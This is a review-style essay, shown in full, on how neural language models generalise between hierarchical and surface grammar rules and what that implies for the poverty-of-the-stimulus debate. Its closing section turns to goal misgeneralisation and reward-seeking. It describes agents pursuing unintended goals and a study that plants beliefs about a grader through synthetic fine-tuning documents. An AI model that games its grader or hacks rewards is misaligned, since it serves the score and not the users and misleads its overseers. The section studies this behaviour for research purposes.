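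Why would predicting whole sentences favour a hierarchical rule? Ahuja and colleagues suggested that a hierarchical grammar is the simpler description of the sentences, even though "agree with the nearest noun" looks like the simpler rule. They tested this on the agreement task with the logarithmic form of Bayes' rule, leaving out a constant that is the same for every grammar:

log posterior = log prior + log likelihood

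They wrote a context-free grammar, which builds phrases inside phrases and makes each verb agree with its subject, and a regular grammar, which generates sentences from left to right and makes each verb agree with the most recent noun. For comparison, they added a flat grammar that simply lists the sentence types and a one-state grammar that lets any type of word follow any other. The prior gave a lower probability to grammars with more symbols and rules. The researchers then scored the grammars on two data sets that fitted both agreement rules, one with 120 sentence types and one with 12:

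| Grammar | Log prior, 120 types | Log likelihood, 120 types | Log posterior, 120 types | Log posterior, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −203 |
| Regular | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −220 |
| Flat | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −311 |
| One-state | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −172 |

On the larger set, the regular grammar fits the data better by 23 units, but its complexity penalty is 252 units larger, so the context-free grammar scores better overall by 229. On the smaller set, the one-state grammar, which contains neither agreement rule, scores best. Consistent with these results, transformers trained on 120 types produced the hierarchically correct main verb almost 100% of the time, while those trained on 12 types did so about 50% of the time, which indicates no overall preference between the rules.

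A model could also get the main verb right by making it agree with the first noun in the sentence, so Ahuja and colleagues checked every verb. The first-noun rule gets all the verbs right in only 33% of sentences, and the transformers did much better. The result of comparing the context-free and regular grammars on the larger set also held for 49 versions of the prior.

Ahuja and colleagues describe the link between the best grammar and the network's behaviour as a correlation. The evidence for it comes mainly from two data sets, which differ in more than variety, because only the larger one contains relative clauses. Another objection, from *Sometimes I am a Tree*, is that the account does not explain why the hierarchical rule appears late or why runs differ. An ideal learner that followed the odds in the table would choose the context-free grammar over the regular one essentially every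 time, but real networks on the question task often behave differently from one another.

### Changing the mixture of sentences

*Sometimes I am a Tree* traced the preference to particular training sentences. The researchers kept the 50,000 questions the same and changed only the statements to copy, which also numbered about 50,000. Some statements used centre embedding, where a relative clause interrupts the main clause, as in "the newts who don't fly do see my yak". In right-branching statements, any relative clause comes at the end.

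Networks strongly favoured the hierarchical rule when all the statements had centre embedding, but all 50 runs failed to learn it when none did. This failure alone is not evidence that the networks preferred the surface rule, because the test sentences were of a type they had not seen in training. With purely right-branching statements, accuracy was about 25%, the score for choosing at random among the four auxiliaries.

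A mixture with 1% centre embedding, or 500 statements, is more informative because the training data included the sentence type. The networks consistently scored 0%, which means they followed the surface rule. At the other end of the range, adding 1% right-branching statements to a set with only centre embedding made the hierarchical rule much less likely. With 10% right-branching statements, the stable runs split between the two rules.

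The tense task avoids the problem of unfamiliar sentences because both kinds of sentence can be ambiguous, so every mixture can include both. With 5% centre embedding, most runs scored below chance on disambiguating sentences with a prepositional phrase, such as "the keys to the cabinet are here". With 50%, most runs learned the hierarchical rule for both kinds of sentence.

The mixture of statement types affected which rule a network learned, while the variety of sentence structures affected whether it settled on a general rule. To test variety, the researchers used only centre-embedded statements, kept their number at 50,000, and changed how many sentence structures they contained. With fewer than five structures, training was stable, but the networks applied the hierarchical rule only to structures like those they had copied. With 5 to 20, accuracy swung during training. With at least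 50, the networks reliably followed the hierarchical rule. When 99% of the statements were right-branching, greater variety in the remaining 1% led networks to settle on the surface rule instead.

Adding or removing sentences usually changes several properties of a text at once. *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (Someya, Svete and colleagues, 2025) isolated one property by reordering the words of each sentence in a fixed, reversible way. This keeps the overall unpredictability of the text constant but changes how well a word's nearest neighbours predict it. Transformers and LSTMs learned the text less well when nearby words were less predictive. The experiment measured how hard a text is to learn, but did not test which of several rules a network learns when all of them fit the training data.

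### Separating pretraining from size

Pretrained models are usually larger than the networks that researchers train from scratch, so a simple comparison confuses the two factors. Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Coloring the Blank Slate*, fine-tuned four pretrained models on ambiguous question data and compared them with small networks that had no pretraining. On disambiguating questions, a one-layer transformer without pretraining began with the main auxiliary only 7% of the time, and an LSTM 11%. To separate pretraining from size, the researchers also replaced the weights of the large models with random ones and trained them for up to 500 passes through the data:

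| Model | Random weights, highest score | Pretrained weights, average score |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | 48% | 87% |
| mT5 (multilingual) | 50% | 99% |
| BART | 40% | 96% |
| mBART (multilingual) | 48% | 59% |

The comparison favours the random models because it sets their best checkpoint against the pretrained models' averages, yet three of the four pretrained models still scored far higher. Unlike the small transformer, the random models did not consistently prefer the surface rule, so pretraining may not explain the entire gap between 7% and 87%. mBART's score also changed widely during fine-tuning, which its average does not show, and its best checkpoint scored above 90%.

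Pretraining could have given mT5 a general preference or direct examples of the correct questions. Mueller and colleagues searched 118.3 million sentences from mT5's pretraining text for statements followed by the matching question. They found 13 such pairs with two auxiliaries, and all 13 fitted both rules. From the frequency of relative clauses on subjects, they estimated that mT5's English pretraining text contained about two pairs that distinguish the rules. That estimate assumes that the two features occur independently. The researchers also did not count questions that appear without a matching statement, such as "Has the dog that hasn't eaten slept?", although these show the correct word order too. Their result shows that pretraining creates the preference, but does not rule out that the model learned it from direct evidence.

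### Depth and the kind of pretraining text

Mueller and Linzen varied the pretrained model itself, starting from public versions of T5 that each differed from a standard version in one architectural setting. Extra parameters improved accuracy most when they came from additional layers. The slope of accuracy against normalised parameter count was 0.70 for layers, 0.25 for the width of the feed-forward parts and 0.13 for the size of the word vectors. McCoy and colleagues had already found that small architectural changes can alter a network's preference. This comparison shows that total size is too crude a description of architecture.

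Next, Mueller and Linzen pretrained their own models on different kinds of text and fine-tuned each on the same ambiguous questions. The table gives the share of disambiguating questions that began with the main auxiliary, for models with eight encoder and eight decoder layers:

| Pretraining text | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to children (CHILDES) | 5 million | 73% |
| Wikipedia | 10 million | 46% |
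| Wikipedia | 100 million | 27% |
| Wikipedia and CHILDES | 105 million | 20% |
| Web text | 100 million | 67% |
| Web text and CHILDES | 105 million | 60% |

Pretraining on speech to children produced a stronger hierarchical preference than pretraining on 20 times as much Wikipedia text. Mueller and Linzen suggest that the smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences in speech to children make grammar easier to learn. Padovani and colleagues found that models trained on Wikipedia did better on subject–verb agreement, but the two results need not conflict. The agreement test measured what models had learned from pretraining, while Mueller and Linzen's test measured how models generalize when they learn a new task.

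Two features of the design make the size of the advantage uncertain. Mueller and Linzen pretrained each model only once and repeated only the fine-tuning, five times per model. The reported variation therefore leaves out differences between pretraining runs, and those differences might explain why the score fell from 46% to 27% with more Wikipedia text. They also chose 130,000 pretraining steps because the CHILDES models did best on the question and passive tasks at that point, then used the same number for Wikipedia. The equal number of steps would therefore favor the CHILDES models, although Mueller and Linzen also tuned the vocabulary size for Wikipedia, which would help the Wikipedia models.

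### Evidence in one language and a test in another

A model that learns an abstract preference for hierarchical rules in pretraining might carry it over to another language. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing the evidence in a model's first language while keeping its second language ambiguous. The rival rules were agreement with the subject and agreement with the nearest noun.

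The experiment had four steps:

1. A parser sorted Wikipedia sentences. Ambiguous sentences had no noun between subject and verb and no embedded clauses, while evidence sentences had both.
2. The researchers trained small GPT-2 models on 50 million tokens of English, German, Russian or Japanese. Some models saw only ambiguous sentences, and others saw an equal mixture of ambiguous and evidence sentences.
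3. They froze the transformer layers and trained the models on 50 million tokens of ambiguous English, so that the models had to learn the new text mainly by adjusting their word vectors.
4. They tested the models on CLAMS, using 50,400 English minimal pairs in which other words separate the subject from the verb.

Each stage made eight passes through its text, and each condition had three seeds. Because both groups saw the same amount of first-language text, extra training cannot explain a difference between them. Accuracy was:

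| First language | Without evidence | With evidence | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56.04% | 61.49% | 5.45 |
| German | 52.83% | 54.52% | 1.68 |
| Russian | 51.07% | 52.11% | 1.04 |
| Japanese | 51.24% | 51.77% | 0.53 |

The German gain differs from the subtraction because of rounding. The 95% credible intervals for the effect excluded zero only for English and German. The models tested for the English result were trained on direct evidence for English agreement in the first stage, so that result shows how much of the evidence still affected them after the second stage, not transfer between languages. Even these models reached only 61%, where chance is 50%.

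The gains may also not come entirely from evidence about agreement. The average distance between subject and verb was 4.33 words in the English text with evidence and 1.64 in the ambiguous text. Training on long distances and embedded clauses could have improved test results whichever rule the sentences supported. A better control would contain equally complex sentences in which the nearest noun always has the same number as the subject.

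A second test, MultiBLiMP, showed gains of 8.53 points for English, 0.56 for Russian and 1.98 for Japanese, but a loss of 2.54 for German. The test had only 130 items, so the German loss amounts to about three items. The intervals for Russian, Japanese and German all included zero, so the test neither confirms nor refutes the order of the languages on CLAMS.

### Shared words or an abstract bias

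Yamaguchi and colleagues then changed how many tokens the two stages shared. A language model represents each token by a number, so the researchers could give "the" one number in the first stage and another in the second. The model then had to learn "the" again as if it were a new word. The gains on CLAMS, in percentage points, were:

| First language | All common tokens shared | 1,000 tokens shared | No tokens shared |
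|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5.45 | 5.76 | 0.79 |
| German | 1.68 | 2.69 | 0.77 |
| Russian | 1.04 | 1.64 | 0.14 |
| Japanese | 0.53 | 0.13 | −0.26 |

With no shared tokens, the credible interval included zero for every language, even when both stages used English and so had identical grammar but different token numbers. A preference for subject agreement that the model could apply to any vocabulary should have remained after this change. The result suggests that much of what the models learned was tied to particular tokens.

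Although the bridge had only 1,000 tokens, they made up about 60% of the running text when both languages were English, and about half of the English text when the first language was German. They could therefore have carried a lot of information about common words.

The evidence for this explanation comes mostly from English. With all four languages combined, the effect of first-language evidence was clearly larger with shared tokens than without them. English contributed about 60% of that combined estimate and was the only language to show a clear difference on its own. The difference for German was in the same direction, but its interval included zero.

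The failure without shared tokens is also only weak evidence that no abstract preference exists. Accuracy in that condition was close to 50%, so the models may not have learned English agreement well enough to apply either rule. Simple pairs such as "the dogs play" and "the dogs plays", for which both rules give the same answer, would serve as a control. Freezing layers may also have made the task harder, and Yamaguchi and colleagues caution that their findings do not extend directly to training that updates the whole model.

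An earlier experiment showed that some structural knowledge can transfer without shared words. In *Injecting structural hints*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023) pretrained GPT-2 models on artificial languages with 500 symbols, then trained them on Wikipedia text in English, Japanese or Basque. In one artificial language, pairs of symbols nested like parentheses. In another, the pairs could cross, but the distances between partners followed the same distribution, so distance could not explain a difference in results between the two. Controls used repeated blocks of symbols or random sequences.

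Models predicted text in all three natural languages best after pretraining on crossing pairs, followed by nested pairs, repeated blocks and random sequences. No symbol corresponded to any word, so the benefit must have come from something more general than word knowledge. The researchers started each new word vector as a copy of a randomly chosen old one, which may have helped the models reuse what they had learned. But better prediction does not show which of two rules a model would choose, so the advantage of crossing pairs does not establish a preference for hierarchy. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured that choice more directly, but their models may have been unable to choose between the rules.

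### The comparison each factor needs

| Factor | Comparison | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Many runs per condition, with every score visible | Treating chance differences as an effect, or an average as typical behaviour |
| Training length | Scores throughout a training period fixed in advance | Treating a temporary preference as the final one |
| Training objective | The same network and data, with only the loss changed | Attributing an effect of architecture to the objective |
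| Architecture | One setting changed at a time, with parameter counts reported | Attributing an effect of depth to size, or the reverse |
| Data mixture | Equal amounts of data, with the tested sentence type present in every condition | Mistaking unfamiliarity with a sentence type for a preference |
| Presence of pretraining | The same architecture with pretrained and with random weights | Attributing an effect of size to pretraining |
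| Kind of pretraining text | Several pretraining runs per text, with settings tuned equally for each | Attributing a lucky run or better tuning to the text |
| Evidence in an earlier language | Equally complex text with and without the evidence, and a check that the model can apply either rule | Mistaking practice with long sentences for a bias, or inability for the absence of one |
| Shared vocabulary | The same two languages with and without shared tokens | Mistaking knowledge of particular words for an abstract bias |

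## What success and failure show about human language learning

Researchers can retrain a language model on data that lacks a certain kind of sentence, or with a different objective, and see what changes. They can't do this with a child, so several groups have used language models to test Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus. What a model's result means for children depends on which part of the argument it bears on.

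### The premise that a model can test

*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* sets out the argument in five steps, which amount to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The speech that children hear fits several rival rules.
2. Children still arrive reliably at the same rule.
3. A learner with only general-purpose biases would not reliably arrive at that rule from the same speech.
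4. Children must therefore have biases specific to language.

Linguists search transcripts to find out what children hear, and one search found that fewer than 0.1% of sentences addressed to children show directly that the main auxiliary moves in a question. In one psychology experiment on what children learn, those between about three and four and a half got 38% of the relevant questions right, and those between four and a half and six got 80% right.

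Researchers can use language models to test premise 3. They can't remove a child's innate biases, but they can train a network with no built-in grammar on about as much language as a child hears. If the network reliably learns the rule, the premise is false for that rule.

If the premise holds, the conclusion still needs a further step, because a bias towards hierarchy might serve other kinds of thinking as well as language. In *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) leave open whether the bias is specific to language. They ask only whether children are "linguistically neutral" learners, with no bias towards the patterns found in human languages.

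### Why success tells more than failure

Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, consider how to find out whether learners need a particular advantage, such as an innate bias or a certain kind of sentence in the input. Researchers train a model without that advantage and test what the model has learned.

If a model succeeds without an advantage that children have, that advantage is not necessary for the model. It is probably not necessary for children either, as long as the model had no other advantage over them that could have made up for the missing one. If the model fails, the result applies to children only if the model had every other advantage they have. Otherwise, it may have failed because it lacked something else.

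The asymmetry is practical rather than logical. Models learn from more words than children do, mostly in edited and punctuated text, and they can hold many earlier words in memory exactly. Researchers can easily reduce the amount of text, but it is much harder to give a model everything children get from seeing and touching things, hearing a speaker's tone of voice and talking with people who answer them.

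This reasoning assumes that an extra source of information never makes learning harder, but that may not always be true. *How poor is the stimulus?* points out that a learner may struggle to work out what people are talking about, and that children have to find the boundaries between words, whereas a model's input already marks them.

A model's success counts against premise 3 only under certain conditions:

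- **The model lacks the bias in question.** Lan and colleagues caution that nobody knows whether current networks are linguistically neutral. Engineers have spent decades developing designs that handle language well, so any relevant bias probably helps.
- **The model learns from no more language than a child.** Estimates of what children hear by the age of five range from 6 to 60 million words. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) objects on these grounds to the claim that large models refute theories of innate grammar, since people learn their language without reading trillions of sentences.
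- **The model doesn't gain too much from repetition.** Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, note that most of the small models they reviewed went through their text between 3 and 10 times, while a child hears each utterance once.
- **No surface rule can pass the test.**
- **The model is about as reliable as children are.** A score slightly above chance does not match what premise 2 says about children.

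Even a success that meets all these conditions would not show that children lack the bias. As Warstadt and Bowman point out, a child born with some crucial knowledge would have an advantage over one who had to learn it, so knowledge that can be learned may still be innate.

### Four constructions at a child's scale

*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* introduced PoSH-Bench, a set of training texts and minimal pairs for four constructions that linguists often cite in this debate:

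| Construction | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Question formation | Can the man the boy did see explain? | Did the man the boy see can explain? |
| Islands | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? |
| Binding | The boy said the girl likes herself | The boy said the girl likes himself |
| "Wanna" | When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? |

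Islands are parts of a sentence, such as "after seeing Jack", whose contents a question word outside them cannot refer to. The "wanna" rule forbids contracting "want to" when the question asks who will perform the second action, as in "Who do you want to laugh?" The test has nine subtypes with 500 sentence pairs each. GPT-5.4 chose the grammatical sentence more than 90% of the time on every subtype, so most of the pairs seem sound.

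The researchers built corpora of 10, 30 and 50 million words, about three quarters of it transcribed speech. They used a parser to remove questions with a relative clause on the subject, which made up 0.22% of sentences. They also removed sentences in which a word like "herself" followed at least two nouns or pronouns, which made up another 0.067%. For comparison, they put such sentences back at their natural rate while keeping the total number of sentences the same. They built another set of corpora from Wikipedia. They trained transformers and LSTMs, with three seeds each, and 5-gram models.

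The filters targeted only question formation and binding. The rules for islands and "wanna" forbid certain sentences, which rarely appear in text anyway. But permitted questions with "wanna" stayed in the corpus, so the models had direct evidence of how people use the word.

After training on 10 million filtered words, transformers scored above chance on all four constructions. The researchers found no consistent benefit from restoring the removed sentences, which provided direct evidence. With those sentences restored, the transformers' scores changed by less than one percentage point on question formation, islands and binding, and their score on "wanna" fell from 77.7% to 64.9%. Across all corpus sizes, the restored sentences helped LSTMs slightly but did not help transformers.

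This is a weak test of direct evidence, because the filters deliberately removed more sentences than necessary. At the stated rates, the smallest corpus would have regained about 3,000 questions and 900 sentences with words like "herself", but an unknown share of them did not distinguish between the rival rules. The transformers also had far more practice than a child. Their training began with 4,000 warm-up steps, about four passes through the smallest corpus at the reported settings.

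### How a 5-gram model did on the same pairs

The researchers interpret the transformers' results as evidence that they can extract hierarchical regularities from indirect evidence. The 5-gram model provides a check on this, because it uses only short word sequences. The table gives accuracy after training on 10 million filtered words, where chance is 50%:

| Test | Transformer | LSTM | 5-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
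| Question formation | 55.7% | 53.4% | 60.7% |
| "Wanna" | 77.7% | 65.3% | 77.4% |
| Islands, all | 68.2% | 74.7% | 58.3% |
| – phrases like "after seeing Jack" | 73.5% | 84.4% | 72.4% |
| – clauses with "whether" or "who" | 93.7% | 92.9% | 76.8% |
| – relative clauses | 37.4% | 46.9% | 25.6% |
| Binding, all | 52.8% | 49.8% | 45.3% |
| – choice between two clauses | 61.0% | 60.4% | 40.4% |
| – extra noun inside the subject | 44.6% | 39.1% | 50.2% |

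The 5-gram model beat the transformer on question formation, so the transformer's 55.7% is not evidence of structural learning. More text did not help, since the transformer trained on 100 million unfiltered words scored 51.9%, which is not significantly different from chance.

The "wanna" scores are almost identical, perhaps because of how the templates are built. The two sentences in a pair differ only in their question word, which is "when", "how", "why" or "where" in the grammatical sentence and "who" or "what" in the ungrammatical one. A model can therefore pass by assigning "how does" a higher probability than "who does", even if it ignores "wanna" and the verb after it. Adding pairs in which "who" is correct, such as "Who do you wanna invite?" and "Why do you wanna invite?", would expose this shortcut.

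The 5-gram model's score on "wanna" was also unstable. When trained on 50 million words, the model scored 74.6% with the filtered corpus but only 5.8% with the corpus that included the restored sentences, although those made up less than 0.3% of the text. A drop that large suggests that a few word counts determined the results for hundreds of similar pairs.

The transformer did better than the 5-gram model on some types of island but not all. The two scored almost the same on phrases like "after seeing Jack". The transformer led by 17 points on clauses with "whether". The 5-gram model also did well on these clauses, which may be because many of the test pairs contrast "whether" with the much more common "that".

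Relative clauses provide a harder test, because the frequency of short word sequences favours the wrong answer. The model has to prefer "What did Ruth who helped the girl like?" to "What did Ruth who helped like the girl?" After 50 million filtered words, LSTMs scored 65.5% on these pairs and the 5-gram model 27.2%. The LSTMs had learned something beyond the frequency of word sequences, although their scores varied widely between seeds. Transformers trained on the same text scored only 41.6% and needed 100 million unfiltered words to reach 65.4%. Even these successes may not require phrase structure, because a network could have learned that a verb like "helped" rarely comes straight before another verb. An n-gram model trained on parts of speech instead of words would test how well that pattern alone predicts the right answer.

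On binding, the transformer scored above chance and the 5-gram model scored below chance, which again suggests that the transformer learned more than word strings. But its success came entirely from pairs like "The boy said the girl likes herself", where the correct noun is also the nearest one. When the subject contained an extra noun, the transformer scored below chance.

A surface rule, "match the gender of the nearest noun", would produce a similar pattern. It gives the right answer in "The boy said that John's sister likes herself" and the wrong one in "The girl said that the man who helped the woman likes himself". PoSH-Bench has templates of both kinds for subjects with an extra noun, so if each kind supplies half the pairs, the rule would score 50% on them. After 100 million words, transformers scored 91.1% on the choice between two clauses and 55.1% on subjects with an extra noun.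 These scores are close to what the rule would produce. Separate scores for each template would show whether the transformers were following the rule.

The results for islands and binding are therefore evidence that models learn more than local word frequency, but the results for question formation and "wanna" are not. None of these results yet shows that a model trained on as much language as a child hears has learned the hierarchical rule.

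### Adding a bias

The researchers also tried giving small transformers a bias that might help, and trained them on 10 million words of the same kind of text:

- **Practice with nesting.** The model first spent 2,000 steps on an artificial language of matching brackets, which could also cross.
- **Sentence structure.** During training, the model had to make its attention follow the grammatical links that a parser had found in each sentence.
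- **A short memory that grows.** The model initially gave much less weight to distant words, and this penalty faded during training.

The last of these imitates the limited memory of young children, which some psychologists think helps them learn grammar by keeping their attention on nearby words. In the tth pass through the text, a word d places back has its attention score reduced by

0.6ᵗ × d

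For a word five places back, the reduction is 3 when t is 1. This multiplies the word's weight, relative to the current word's, by e⁻³, or about 0.05. By the tenth pass the factor is about 0.97, so the penalty has almost disappeared.

The model trained with sentence structure did best on three broad tests of grammar, including BLiMP, followed by the one with the growing memory. The differences were smaller and less consistent on PoSH-Bench. Sentence structure helped with binding and question formation there, and the combination of bracket practice and growing memory helped with islands, but no bias helped with everything.

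The researchers tried only one version of each bias, with fixed settings, so these results do not show that a hierarchical bias is useless. If one of the biases had raised the model to a child's level, that would have shown only that the bias was sufficient. The parser also gave the model information about individual sentences, which is a much larger advantage than a general expectation that sentences have structure.

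### What a failure can establish

*How poor is the stimulus?* reports a clear failure. The researchers trained LSTMs and transformers on speech to children from the CHILDES database, which came to 9.6 million words including the portion held out for testing. Both predicted new utterances better than a 5-gram model, so they had learned the general statistics of the text. But when they had to choose among six versions of a question, they chose the two that fit a fully hierarchical rule only 26% of the time for LSTMs and 27% for transformers, compared with 33% expected from random choice.

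A second experiment trained the networks to turn statements into questions, using 10,870 pairs from the same kind of speech. They almost always began ordinary held-out questions with the right word, but on sentences where the two rules give different results, they followed the first-auxiliary rule more often than the hierarchical one. Training them first on the full CHILDES text helped the LSTMs slightly but made the transformers worse.

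These results show that a learner can capture the statistics of children's input without generalising like a child. Either some other general-purpose learner would succeed, or only a learner with a hierarchical bias would. The researchers favour the second explanation. They argue that LSTMs and transformers are the best general-purpose learners available for language, and would probably have learned the rule if the input contained clear evidence for it.

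That inference depends on how representative the trained networks were. On artificial data, changing the training length, the objective or the mix of sentences has reversed a network's preference, so two designs trained in one way are a small sample of general-purpose learners. The amount of training text was also near the low end of the 10 to 33 million words American children hear by age three, and the text lacked tone of voice, visual information and social interaction.

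*How poor is the stimulus?* also says that its test supports stronger conclusions about failure than about success. A network that fails the test has certainly not learned questions as children do, but one that passes might be using a shortcut. This is consistent with Warstadt and Bowman's apparently opposite claim, because they ask what children need in order to learn language. A network's failure is weak evidence about that if the network lacked something else that children have.

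Lan and colleagues tried to find out whether a failure came from the model or from its training text. They studied sentences in which one question word fills two gaps:

- I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon.
- I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon.

The test sentences contained either a parasitic gap or across-the-board movement. In both types, "who" is also the person who will be annoyed, so adding "you" after "annoy" makes the sentence ungrammatical. The researchers tested seven models, comparing the probabilities of "soon" and "you" after "annoy". Apart from GPT-3, no model preferred "soon" in more than 18.1% of the parasitic-gap sentences or 30.1% of the across-the-board sentences.

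A model might know the pattern but still prefer "you" because it is such a common word. Lan and colleagues therefore also used a relative measure. Let

d = log P(soon) − log P(you)

for the word after "annoy". They calculated d once for a sentence with "who" and once for a matching sentence without a gap, such as "I know that John's talking to Mary is going to annoy". A model passes if d is higher with "who". If d is −3 with "who" and −5 with "that", the model passes the relative test even though it prefers "you" both times.

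They then retrained one model, a transformer that had learned from about 90 million tokens of Wikipedia text, after adding 200 simpler sentences with these patterns and their counterparts without gaps:

| Pattern | Measure | Original text | With added sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasitic gap | Prefers the grammatical continuation | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Parasitic gap | Relative measure | 14.4% | 65.5% |
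| Across-the-board | Prefers the grammatical continuation | 13.7% | 35.8% |
| Across-the-board | Relative measure | 56.7% | 97.2% |

The retraining works like a control task because it shows that the model could improve once its text contained the evidence. Lan and colleagues tentatively conclude that the original text contained too little evidence for a neutral learner to acquire the patterns, though they acknowledge that a better learner might have found other evidence there.

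The improvement may also reflect a shallow word association. The added sentences, like the test sentences, began with "I know who" or "I know that", so the model could have learned that "who" makes an adverb more likely after a later verb and "that" makes an object more likely. Lan and colleagues mention this possibility but do not test it. Sentences such as "I know who said that John will annoy you soon" would test it, because they contain "who" but still need the object. The result also comes from a single random seed. Even after retraining, the model preferred the ungrammatical continuation in almost 95% of the parasitic-gap sentences.

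Comparing a model with an ideal learner is another way to locate the cause of a failure, provided both have the same task and information. Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, trained transformers on invented nouns, each naming objects that shared a shape but varied in colour and texture. The models learned each noun's shape perfectly but scored only 51% to 52% on new nouns, where chance was 50%. A Bayesian model recovered the regularity from the same text, so Cacioli attributed the failure to the transformers. However, the tasks differed. The Bayesian model only had to estimate how consistent shapes were within each category, while the transformers had to choose between two shapes for a noun absent from their training, which a learner cannot do just by knowing that shape matters.

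### The dispute over what models can teach about people

In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) treat models as working examples of how a system can learn language, which can suggest hypotheses about people. They disagree with linguists who think that models would be uninformative about people even if they passed every test, and with engineers and cognitive scientists who think that models' success has made linguistic theory obsolete. They answered 25 commentaries on the article in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026).

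Futrell and Mahowald argue that a system can learn hierarchical structure from strings of words, just as children learn it from a stream of sound. They are responding to the objection that human language rests on such structure, while language models are statistical systems trained on strings. They cite the transformers of Ahuja and colleagues, which came to follow the hierarchical question rule after learning only to predict words. This shows that such learning is possible, but those transformers learned from artificial sentences, so it doesn't show that ordinary speech to children would be enough.

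Another objection compares neural networks to the epicycles of ancient astronomy, which could reproduce almost any planetary motion and so explained none. If a network can learn any pattern, we learn nothing about English from its success with English. Futrell and Mahowald reply by citing experiments they co-authored, in which models learned altered versions of English that break the usual rules of human languages. Every altered version was harder to learn than real English. The networks therefore have biases that suit language to some extent, though these may not be the same as children's biases.

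The computational linguist Philip Resnik doubts that similar behaviour implies similar mechanisms. Sharks find prey by sensing electric fields and dolphins by listening for echoes, so studying one might mislead a scientist about the other. Futrell and Mahowald answer that dolphin scientists would still learn a great deal from sharks, because the comparison would show which parts of their theory the task requires. On this view, models are better evidence of what language learning can do without than of how people learn language. Warstadt and Bowman take a similar position.

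Futrell and Mahowald take a narrower position on innateness than many of their critics suggest. They say that language models count only against the view that innate biases must be specific to language and must rule out other grammars absolutely, not against innate biases in general. Large networks seem to work with many soft preferences, some of which are also useful for other tasks. Rawski and Heinz object that every learner has absolute limits on the rules it can represent. Futrell and Mahowald accept this but consider those limits less important than the learner's preferences among the rules it can represent.

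The best evidence for their position comes from models trained on far more text than any child hears. These models show that soft, general biases can be enough when text is plentiful, but premise 3 is about the amount of language a child hears. Bazin and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words or fewer did not consistently reach human-level scores on any of the grammar tests they reviewed. They conclude that current models neither refute the poverty of the stimulus argument nor prove that language-specific biases are necessary.

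Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Bazin and colleagues look for scores near 90%, roughly the human level on BLiMP, while PoSH-Bench tests whether a model beats chance and improves as children do. On binding, children's accuracy rises from 57.5% at about four to 89.4% at about six, while transformers reach 73.1% after 100 million words. But the children did comprehension tasks with sentences from other experiments, while the models were scored on the probabilities they assigned to template sentences. Nobody can say how much of the gap comes from learning until children and models are tested on the same sentences.

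## Testing which goal a model has learned when several fit its training

A model's training can fit several goals, just as it can fit several grammatical rules. Suppose a company trains a coding assistant by reinforcement learning, using an automated grader to reward its answers. The assistant could learn to help the user or to score well with the grader. If the grader rewards exactly what helps users, both goals lead to the same answers throughout training, so no one can tell from the training record which one the assistant learned. A test has to create a situation in which the most helpful answer differs from the one the grader would score highest.

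### A coin that always lay at the end of the level

In the classic demonstration, which predates today's language models, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game that rewards the player for reaching a coin (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and running to the right earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, agents often ran past it to the end of the level. They still handled the obstacles well, so they had kept their skills but used them for an unintended goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

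Moving the coin showed that the agents weren't pursuing it, but didn't show exactly what they were pursuing. The goals "run to the right" and "reach the final wall" both fit the training levels, and an agent with either goal would miss the moved coin.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) covers many more combinations of training and test than earlier work, with over 100 sequences of training tasks and more than 250 unfamiliar environments. It reports that salient features help drive what agents do in those environments. This is similar to the finding that language models tend to use whichever feature they detect most easily.

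In CoinRun, agents missed the coin less often when the researchers placed it at random in a small share of the training levels, because running to the right then sometimes failed. This kind of inoculation does not work in the same way against the goal "score well with the grader". The grader assigns the reward, so a model that correctly predicts the grader's judgment will do well on any example a developer adds. The experimenter therefore has to use a test after training to tell the goals apart.

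### Teaching a model what its grader wants

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested which goal a model had learned by changing what it believed about its grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it bases its behaviour on what it thinks the grader rewards. Reward hacking, by contrast, means earning a high reward through actions the designers did not intend.

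Reward-seeking and hacking can occur separately, as Meinke (2026) explains in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. A model that considers cheating on a coding test but decides against it because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward without hacking. A simple game-playing agent that spins a boat in circles to collect points is hacking without any concept of a grader. Counting hacks would therefore be a poor test of which goal a model has.

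The obvious method is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but capable models may disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a test. The researchers instead fine-tuned models on synthetic documents, which a language model had written as though the preference were an established fact. Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes the procedure:

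1. Describe a world in which an OpenAI grader prefers one style of Python code and another party prefers the opposite style.
2. Have a language model expand the description into about 4,600 documents per party, such as news articles, memos and textbooks.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same coding tasks and count how often each style appears.

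The other party was either the users, OpenAI's leadership or European Union law. The researchers included the law as a control because it has no natural role in a model's training. They used three choices of style, none of which has a right answer: building a list in a single expression (a "comprehension") or in a loop, using single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or letting the program fail. The documents covered only what each party preferred. If they had described AI models adopting a style, the fine-tuned model might have just imitated those models.

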